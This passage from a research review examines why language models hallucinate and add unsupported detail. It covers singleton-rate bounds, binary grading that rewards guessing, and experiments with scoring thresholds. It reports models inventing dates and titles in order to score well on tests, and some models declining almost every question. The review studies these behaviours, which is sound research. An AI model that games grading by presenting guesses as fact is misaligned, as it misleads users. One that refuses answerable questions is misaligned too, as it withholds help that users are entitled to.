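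It is also unclear how well anyone can measure granularity in free text. Ellinger and Groh asked two people to judge, for each of 200 pairs of answers, which answer was finer-grained, or whether the two were equal or could not be compared. The two people chose the same label for 68% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.55, a level of agreement usually described as moderate.

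The two annotators then settled their differences, and Ellinger and Groh compared automatic measures with the final labels on the 162 pairs that could be ordered. Kappa was only 0.26 for Granuscore, 0.38 for a word count, 0.48 for the two combined, and 0.57 for a language model acting as judge. The task was harder than sorting GRANOLA-EQ lists because about half of these pairs were equally detailed. Still, results about dates, where a program can determine the level of detail, are more trustworthy than results about open-ended answers. All of these tests use short questions in English, so they are poor evidence about how much unsupported detail a model puts into a long report.

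### Models that have only been pretrained

None of this explains why the models give so much detail. All four models that Ellinger and Groh tested had gone through post-training, and the results would look the same whether the habit came from pretraining, human raters or the way developers grade answers.

Older experiments on models that had only been pretrained hint at only a slight preference for specific words. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, had five such models fill in sentences like "Toronto is located in ___", and compared the probability of a finer correct word, "Ontario", with that of a coarser one, "Canada". Across five kinds of question, the models favoured the finer word between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

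In *Abstraction Alignment* (2024), Boggust, Bang and colleagues repeated the test on three of those kinds of question, but used WordNet to compare whole groups of finer and coarser words rather than one fine answer with one coarse answer. For BERT-large, a model from 2018, the preference for finer answers about locations rose from 42% to 97%.

They also found that small probabilities on many specific words often added up to high confidence in a broader one. Asked for the profession of a musician called Push Button, one model answered "photographer", when the correct answer was "composer". But all of its probability was on kinds of artist, and "artist" would have been correct. A model that picks the single most probable word never adds these probabilities together. It picks "photographer" if that word is more probable than any other single word, including "artist", and how often each word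 appears in such sentences affects the choice as much as whether it is true.

GPT-2, the only one of the five models that writes text from left to right as today's chatbots do, did not follow this pattern consistently. It strongly preferred finer answers for birthplaces (98%), showed almost no preference for occupations (52%), and leaned slightly towards coarser answers for locations (45%).

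## Mathematical arguments about pretraining

The fill-in-the-blank experiments show which words older base models favour, but they don't explain why a base model would write something false. If every sentence in the training text were true, a model that matched that text perfectly would never make a mistake. Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model will make mistakes even then, and they prove a lower limit on how many. Their proof is about false statements in general, so applying it to excess detail requires an additional inference.

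### From writing statements to checking them

Kalai and colleagues sort all the strings a model might write, except gibberish, into valid ones (V) and errors (E). "Mark Bils was born on December 1, 1958" and "I don't know when Mark Bils was born" are valid, while the first sentence with the date changed to March 22 is an error. They assume the training text contains only valid strings. Real text also contains falsehoods, but these would probably add to a model's mistakes, so the result should still hold.

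A base model gives every string a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E. A useless model can have an error rate of zero, for example by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting random training documents. The proof therefore has to use the fact that pretraining trains models to predict text well, which neither of these models does.

The central step compares writing with an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Imagine a pile of strings, half drawn from the same source as the training text and half picked at random from the errors. The task is to label each string valid or false. Any language model can serve as the labeller: a string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as false otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of wrong labels, then:

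err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration. Strings with a model probability above 1/|E| make up some share of the model's output and some share of real text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

The inequality holds because either kind of labelling mistake implies writing mistakes. The labeller accepts a false string only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. That string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the strings to be labelled, so it contributes at least twice as much to the writing error as to the labelling error.

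Now suppose the labeller rejects true strings because the model gives them low probabilities. If δ is small, low-probability strings must still appear in the model's output about as often as in real text. True strings can make up only a small part of that low-probability output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false strings.

For example, a birthday that never appears in the training text has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that has learned nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the labeller rejects every date. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the pile, so err_iiv is 1/2. No string passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The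 model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

The result is very different for spelling, because misspelled words break patterns that a model can learn from other words. The model therefore labels them almost perfectly, and the inequality's lower bound on errors is close to zero.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The inequality would not constrain a model with a large δ, but pretraining tends to make δ small. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 60% of real text but only 50% of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities so they still add up to 1, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the loss changes as this number moves away from 1. If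 the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and training has reached a point where no small adjustment reduces the loss, δ must be zero.

This condition is much weaker than the usual kind of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every string the same probability would meet it without having learned anything. The argument therefore doesn't require base models to be well calibrated at every level of confidence, although measurements suggest that they often are.

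### Facts that appear only once

The inequality does not specify how often the labeller fails. To estimate this, Kalai and colleagues study "arbitrary facts", such as people's birthdays, which follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict others. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set such as the days of the year, and the training text contains either that answer or "I don't know".

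The estimate uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples. It relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, about one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of training examples are singletons, about 20% of future questions will have answers that the training text never gave.

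Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a bound of this kind for models that write freely. The 2025 version adds questions and the option of saying "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The term with N allows for luck in which examples the training text happens to contain. For birthdays with 20% singletons and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the numbers are:

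| Training examples | Singleton rate | 2/364 | Allowance for luck | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

The formula guarantees nothing with 300,000 examples, because the allowance for luck exceeds 0.20. With 100 million examples, the guarantee is nearly as strong as possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 0.20.

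The singleton rate is the share of training examples that give a birthday mentioned only once, not the share of people whose birthdays appear once. If ten training examples mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people are singletons. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often it comes up, so Kalai and colleagues' summary of their result as errors on "at least 20% of birthday facts" is looser than the theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply that models get the singletons wrong. The model they describe memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear only once, and makes all its errors on answers that don't appear there.

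### Why "I don't know" in the training text doesn't help

Examples of people declining to answer aren't enough to teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, as the model in Kalai and colleagues' proof shows. Suppose that text about people's birthdays answers the question 90% of the time and says "I don't know" 10% of the time. For a birthday it has never seen, the model copies these proportions, declining 10% of the time and otherwise picking one of the 365 dates at random, so it is wrong almost 90% of the time.

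This model is perfectly calibrated by the theorem's standard. It declines to answer as often as the writers did, even though they declined when they didn't know the answer and the model never knows it. The model would be right to decline every such question, but it would then say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, and the pretraining loss penalises that mismatch.

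### What the theorem leaves out about detail

In this model of arbitrary facts, the only possible responses to a birthday question are 365 dates and "I don't know". That fits the example of Kalai's birthday, where DeepSeek-V3's three answers had nothing in common, but not the Bils example, because "1958" isn't one of the possible responses. Kalai and colleagues mention "omitting details" as a way to signal uncertainty but leave it out of their analysis.

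The reasoning about "I don't know" can be extended to coarser answers, though this goes beyond the original proof. Suppose that texts about people's births give the full date 95% of the time and only the year 5% of the time, and that a model has learned only that Bils was born in 1958. If the model copies those proportions, it will write a full date 95% of the time, and nearly all those dates will be wrong.

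A model that always picks the most probable next word would do even worse. The year alone, "1958", is by far the most probable complete answer at 5%, while each full date has a probability of only 0.26% (0.95 ÷ 365). But the model writes one word at a time. After "Mark Bils was born", the word "on" has a probability of 95% and "in" has 5%, so the model writes "on", which has to be followed by a day.

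Kalai and colleagues argue that word-by-word writing doesn't cause base models' errors, and their theorem holds without it. In this example, though, writing word by word determines how much detail the model gives.

### Copying the form of well-informed text

The 95% is invented, and real training text may not be so one-sided. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models sometimes favor other features of text, such as fluency or "specific formats that appeared in the training corpora", over factual accuracy. They give the Bils answers as an example of a preference for the full-date format. Training text could plausibly teach this preference, because people who write biographies usually look up the dates, and people who don't know a date mostly don't write about it. The text would then contain many full dates and few admissions that the writer doesn't know one.

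An example in the paper by Kalai and colleagues fits this conjecture. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three invented a title and added a university and year that they hadn't been asked for: Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. (Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.) People often give a dissertation's title together with its university and year, and the chatbots followed that pattern. But these chatbots had been post-trained, so they may have learned to do this after pretraining.

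The available counts of words in training text are about hedges. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) reports how often certain phrases appear in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, within a widely used training collection called the Pile:

| Phrases | In questions, per million words | In answers, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
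| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The people answering used these phrases of doubt about four times as often as the phrases of certainty. This counts against the idea that training text always sounds confident, at least on this site. But some of the apparent doubt is only politeness. In a sample of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think you meant to write...".

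Stack Exchange is also a poor guide to hedging in other text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that the use of hedges depends heavily on the kind of text. A forum answer about a software bug may contain several, while an encyclopedia entry states a birth date without any.

People often round when they don't know an exact value, as Ulmer and colleagues note, and percentages in the Pile cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. Some of these are coarser answers written as exact figures, since a writer who puts "50%" may mean "roughly half". Others are figures that really are exact, webpage code such as "width:100%", or fixed phrases like "95% confidence interval".

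No one seems to have published a count of how often training text gives only a year where the writer could have given a full date, or a country where the writer could have named a city. Without one, the imitation hypothesis remains a reasonable guess about the training text. It could explain why models choose a full date over a year, which the singleton theorem can't, but there is much less evidence for it.

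### Experiments on one-off facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier version of the singleton bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models on film facts with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. These models choose each entry based only on the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

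The theory predicts this direction. The 50% rate doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as one-off facts became more common.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples and worsened its calibration, but false statements fell by about 40%. This is consistent with the theory, in which greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the minimum error rate.

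However, a lower minimum doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements. Repeating examples early in training reduced false statements, but only by 8–10%.

Miao and Kearns also got the 40% figure by measuring false statements in biographies the model wrote freely, so it could avoid errors by writing about people it had learned well. They separately tested recall with prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", where the model can't choose the person, just as it can't when a user asks about someone. Accuracy on these prompts stayed at roughly the level it had reached before the repetition, so the repetition wouldn't have helped a user who asked about Mark Bils. Models trained normally kept improving slowly.

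The experiment can't test the imitation hypothesis, because the biographies varied in wording but always gave the birthday as a full date. A version in which some biographies gave only the year could test it. If models copy formats, they should give full dates more often when more of the training biographies do, even for people whose birthdays they have never seen.

### Errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain

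The bound for arbitrary facts concerns answers missing from the training text, but models also make mistakes about facts they have learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was being described. They also asked separately about that fact for each scientist.

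They tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting on 2,925 questions. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of the errors. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors.

Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations in the training text crowd out the relevant fact. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so the role of more specific associations remains a hypothesis. The models had to choose one of two names and couldn't decline or give a less specific answer. The results don't contradict the singleton bound, but they show that a false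 answer doesn't prove the model never learned the fact.

Some errors come from the training text itself. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these errors but leave them out of their proof. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined software packages that eight models had invented when writing code. For one model, about 72% of the invented names appeared in pretraining text. Only one of the eight models had public training data, so the matches for the others are indirect evidence.

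### Whether the errors are built into the architecture

Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that survive post-training on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation and blame the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer always produces a next piece of text, and a high probability for that piece reflects how common similar text was in training, not whether the claim is true. Where the training text is sparse, the model continues the nearest pattern, so it invents biographies of scholars who never existed.

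Their best argument is that "I don't know" is just another pattern, which a model writes where similar text contains it. Nothing ties the phrase to a gap in the model's own knowledge. The calibrated model in Kalai and colleagues' proof behaves this way, declining to answer at the same rate as people did.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested a separate program that checked each claim against a structured database and forced the model to decline to answer if the claim failed. The combined system gave no false answers. They conclude that only an outside check, not changes to incentives, prompts or fine-tuning, can eliminate hallucination.

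The experiment shows that a checker that already has the correct answers can block wrong ones, but it doesn't show that only such a checker could. Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A system that answers only what it can find in a database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This system isn't a transformer, so it doesn't show what transformers can do, but it shows that a system can answer some questions and decline the rest without error.

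Their more important reply is that the inequality guarantees errors only for calibrated base models. Post-training can use a different objective that doesn't require keeping δ small, so a model can learn to say "I don't know" much more often than people do in the training text. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn abstention as a pattern, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it can only guess. Google's models, for example, reduced their errors in Artificial Analysis's test mainly by declining more often. The inequality can't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether a model can tell which questions to decline.

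Changing the architecture wouldn't remove the errors that the singleton bound describes, because Kalai and Vempala's proof doesn't depend on the transformer. Architecture does matter for other errors, and Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Such a model can't determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" is too far back. It must get at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text it trains on.

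Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue more broadly that hallucination is inevitable. For any list of models that a computer could generate, they define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on one question, from the second model's answer on another, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. They also point to questions that no program can always answer correctly, such as whether a piece of code will ever stop running.

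These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly. This makes false statements unavoidable only if the model has to answer or if declining counts as an error. A model that says "I don't know" about the code hasn't asserted anything false.

Their argument about storage is more relevant to invented dates. A model has finite capacity and can't compress facts without a pattern, such as dates, into a rule, so it can retain only a limited number of them. This may explain why a model retains the year of someone's birth but loses the day, though it doesn't explain why the model then writes a day anyway.

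## Right-or-wrong grading and tests that change the scoring rule

Post-training could teach a model to give only the year of someone's birth when it hasn't learned the exact date, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

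The claim about scores is a mathematical fact, but the claim about developers and the step from guessing to giving too much detail are harder to establish.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. Suppose a model is given this rule and a question whose answer is uncertain. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is correct, so the model must assign at least one of them a probability above zero. That probability is the answer's average score, so by the model's own estimate, giving that answer scores better on average than declining, however uncertain the answer is.

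If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, a guessed date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing adds about 0.003 points on average. A wrong guess scores zero, the same as declining to answer. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would finish about 27 points ahead, on average, of one that always declined.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models that can search, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining when a search finds nothing conclusive. The proof assumes that the test gives no credit for declining, so it doesn't apply, for example, to many questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA, where the facts supplied don't show who did something and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

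### How common binary grading is

To find out how often developers face this incentive, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know":

| Tests | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the reference answer exactly |
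| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | An answer equivalent to the reference |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer |
| SWE-bench | A software fix that passes the tests |
| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions |

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an honest "I don't know" could score below an invented answer, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

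Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, or how closely models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. This doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the main score is still accuracy. Calibration doesn't measure hallucination either, since a model could get every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated by stating 0% confidence each time.

The survey covers the tests that attracted the most attention, not a random sample. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and some allow "I don't know". But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds that four other well-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining to answer. A blind guess on a four-option MMLU question earns a quarter of a point on average.

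For explaining excess detail, the survey's more serious limitation is that few of the ten tests could reward a model for writing a full date where it should have written a year. Multiple-choice questions don't let a model give a less specific answer, and a software fix either passes or fails. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception because it includes some short-answer questions. Models could learn a general habit of committing to an answer from these tests, but the survey can't show that this habit affects how much detail they give.

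### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows what an accuracy score leaves out. In OpenAI's announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on it:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, o4-mini is right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half the time for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

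The ranking depends on there being no penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 0.05 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead. If each lost a full point, both models would have negative scores, and a model that declined every question would beat them.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) gives a similar example with two smaller models from other companies. It checks whether a model's response matches the description of the person or thing in the question. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching responses in 38.8% of cases, but Llama gave false responses in 30% and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined far more often.

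Neither comparison proves that binary grading caused the guessing. The models differ in their training data, size and post-training, and any of these could affect how often they decline to answer. The comparisons show only that models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in how many errors they make.

### Three ways to score a birth date

To extend the argument to detail, suppose a calibrated model with partial information is asked when someone was born. It assigns a 10% probability to its best full date, March 22, 1958, 80% to the year and 99% to the century. Its best answer depends on how the test scores each reply.

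Under binary grading with the full date as the reference answer, only a full date can earn a point. "March 22, 1958" scores 0.10 on average, while "1958" scores nothing, even though it is eight times as likely to be true. To score highest, the model should give the full date. Kalai and colleagues make this point when they write that binary grading gives no credit to answers that "omit dubious details".

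Suppose the test keeps the same reference answer but takes away a point for each error. The full date now averages 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, so the model should no longer give it. "1958" is still a bad answer too. A strict grader would mark it wrong even if the year were right. A lenient one would give a correct year 0 because it is incomplete, but would still take away a point in the 20% of cases where the year is wrong. "1958" therefore averages −0.20 at best, and the model should say "I don't know".

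Ellinger and Groh's utility also subtracts a point for an error, but it gives 0.54 points for a correct year and 0.18 for a correct century. In the earlier example, the year then scores 0.23 and the century scores 0.99 × 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17, so "1958" is now the best of these answers.

| Answer | Binary grading | Penalty for errors, full-date reference | Penalty for errors, credit for coarser answers |
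|---|---|---|---|
| "March 22, 1958" | **0.10** | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| "1958" | 0 | −0.20 at best | **0.23** |
| "The twentieth century" | 0 | −0.01 at best | 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | **0** | 0 |

If the scoring rule only adds a penalty for wrong answers, the model refuses instead of making a bad guess, and the reader loses a year that is probably right. The model has a reason to give the year only if the year earns credit. More detailed answers must also earn more credit, or "the twentieth century" would win with a score of 0.99. The result can change if the model has other options. Under the last rule, for example, "the 1950s" would beat "1958" if the model were more than about 91% sure of the decade.

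The net score on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge subtracts wrong answers from right ones but gives no credit for coarser answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the test's original version, a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and earns the same as "I don't know".

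A model with high confidence in "25" but not in the decimal would therefore gain nothing by answering "25", and would lose a point if "25" were wrong. This scoring is defensible here because the question asks for a decimal place. Still, the test can reward a model for learning to decline but not for learning to round.

Penalties also make refusing everything look good. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. All the models had been instructed to answer only if confident and told that declining was better than being wrong.

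### Stating the threshold in the prompt

If a test doesn't state its penalty for errors, it is unclear how cautious the model should be. Kalai and colleagues propose adding instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points.

The size of the penalty makes the instruction consistent with the scores. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

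p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

When p equals t, the expected score is t − t = 0, the same as declining. Answering scores better than declining when p is above t and worse when p is below it. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.9 requires 9. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that penalty matches a threshold of two-thirds.) A threshold of 0 means no penalty for errors, which is the same as binary grading.

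Some school and university entrance exams have used penalties like this and explained them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models. If the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every level of caution, whereas a hidden threshold favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the test's designer. They also want developers of established tests, such as SWE-bench, to adopt the rule, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence alongside many accuracy tests.

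Part of the proposal fits coarser answers well. Kalai and colleagues say a model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident". In the birth-date example, that would be "1958" if t is 0.75 and "the twentieth century" if t is 0.9. Goldsmith and colleagues proposed almost the same rule for human witnesses.

The scoring doesn't match this description, because it has only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". If the reference is a full date, a model that follows the advice and says "1958" gains nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are incomplete but defend them as a practical improvement on two.

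### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models act on such thresholds. The study used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from four openly available model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of post-training.

The prompts used a later version of the rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and declining earns t. The best decision is the same, because answering earns p on average and declining earns t. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the checkpoints declined, on average, across 500 questions.

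| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make models abstain at least as often. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. When the prompt had no threshold and simply told models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained on 55% of the questions.

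Moon also tested four other open models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line. These models had more room to decline further than the one that already declined 93%, but a higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, unless the threshold changes how sure the model is. Without the extra line, the checkpoints made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40%.

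The models might have followed the rule badly because they couldn't estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. To check this, Moon showed them their own answers, stated the probability that each was correct, and asked whether they would give the answer or abstain. If that probability was 0.8, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two of the model families gave their own estimates about as much weight as the stated probability, so their results are harder to interpret. For the others, an inability to estimate their own accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

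A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert that reply into a probability of being right, and had a program release only answers above the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the program released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions. At 0.5 it clearly scored better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to show which was better. When the program applied a conversion based on one set of questions to another set, it sometimes scored worse than declining every question would have.

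These models are small, and larger ones may do better. At a threshold of 0.75, one larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above a model that always abstains, while all 12 small checkpoints scored below that level. Moon also describes a later test by Kalai's team in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a model that always abstains, because they answered too many questions incorrectly. Models can also abstain too often. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told that the threshold was only 10%.

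### Announcing a reward for declining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". At 70% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, the same as for declining, so answering is worthwhile only above that level. In the same prompt, they asked the model how confident it was and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined, the researchers asked for its best guess to find out whether declining had avoided an error or withheld a correct answer.

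They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, out of answers given | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The simple instruction to say "I don't know" led to the fewest errors, but it also made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. With this instruction, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions, compared with 45% with I-CALM. The low figure resembles Moon's finding that naming a way to decline can make small models decline almost everything.

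I-CALM isn't clearly better than ranking answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the same number of top-ranked answers. For GPT-5 mini, ranking gave an error rate of 32%, slightly lower than I-CALM's. For the Llama model, I-CALM's error rate was lower, at 52% against 57% for ranking.

Zong and colleagues also tested extreme payoffs to see which ones affected the model's behavior. With a 100-point penalty for errors, a calibrated model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its would-be errors when the penalty was 100 points (47%) as when it was 1 point (48%). Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 points to 40 increased this share to 78%. Even then, the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, although it should never answer when declining earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1.

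By contrast, raising the reward for declining from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on the open models. Moon suggests that both results could hold if models respond to whether declining earns any reward, and much less to its size. Either way, models don't seem to calculate the best response from the numbers in a prompt.

Both studies sorted replies only into right, wrong and declined, so they can't show whether a model would give only the year if that earned points. Ellinger and Groh came closer to testing this by telling their four models to give the most specific answer they could rely on, to be less specific when details were uncertain, and to decline if they had no reliable answer. On dates, this raised average utility by 0.10 for Gemma and by 0.03 or less for Ministral and Qwen, but lowered it slightly for LFM. The prompt didn't state how many points each level of detail was worth, so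 their work doesn't test the effect of explicit partial credit.

### Whether grading causes models to guess

The experiments with stated thresholds and payoffs don't test the main causal claim, that models learn to guess because training rewards guessing. The points appeared only in the prompt, and the models never received them as rewards. A model could have learned to guess this way and still ignore points described in a prompt.

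The proof doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants a high score but doesn't explain how a model would come to adopt it. Kalai and colleagues write that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argue that accuracy leaderboards lead developers to build models that guess. Ravikumar distinguishes the rewards used in training from the scores used to compare finished models. Unless its questions are also used for training, a leaderboard can only influence which version of a model a company releases and what the company tries to improve next.

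Ravikumar cites two studies of how training affects models. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on maths problems, which rewarded only correct numbers, made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining, averaged over two pairs of models. Both results fit the argument, but neither study compares binary rewards with rewards that credit declining, so another part of the training could be responsible.

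The incentive to guess may also be too weak to matter for some questions. If a model knows nothing about a birthday, it would need hundreds of attempts before a guess was likely to earn a reward, so training would rarely reinforce guessing. The incentive should be stronger when the model's guesses are right 10% or 20% of the time. Binary rewards would therefore explain answers that add an uncertain day to a known year better than they explain pure inventions, such as the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

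The evidence that leaderboards push companies to build models that guess is weaker. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the tests in the survey. Companies clearly care about these scores, but that doesn't show that any company rejected a more cautious model because it scored lower. OpenAI's own figures for SimpleQA count against a strong version of the claim, because they show that the company released a newer model that was two points less accurate and declined about half the questions. Google's newer models also decline more often than their predecessors. If there is pressure to guess, it is evidently too weak to stop developers from making models more cautious.

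To test the causal claim directly, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same questions, changing only the scoring rule, and then ask each copy about people who weren't in the training questions. If the reasoning in the birth-date example is right, binary grading should produce more full dates, an error penalty with full-date references should produce more refusals, and graded credit should produce more years. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), whom Moon cites, tested part of this by training separate models for different error penalties. At high penalties, these models did better than an external confidence threshold, so the reward can affect when a model declines.

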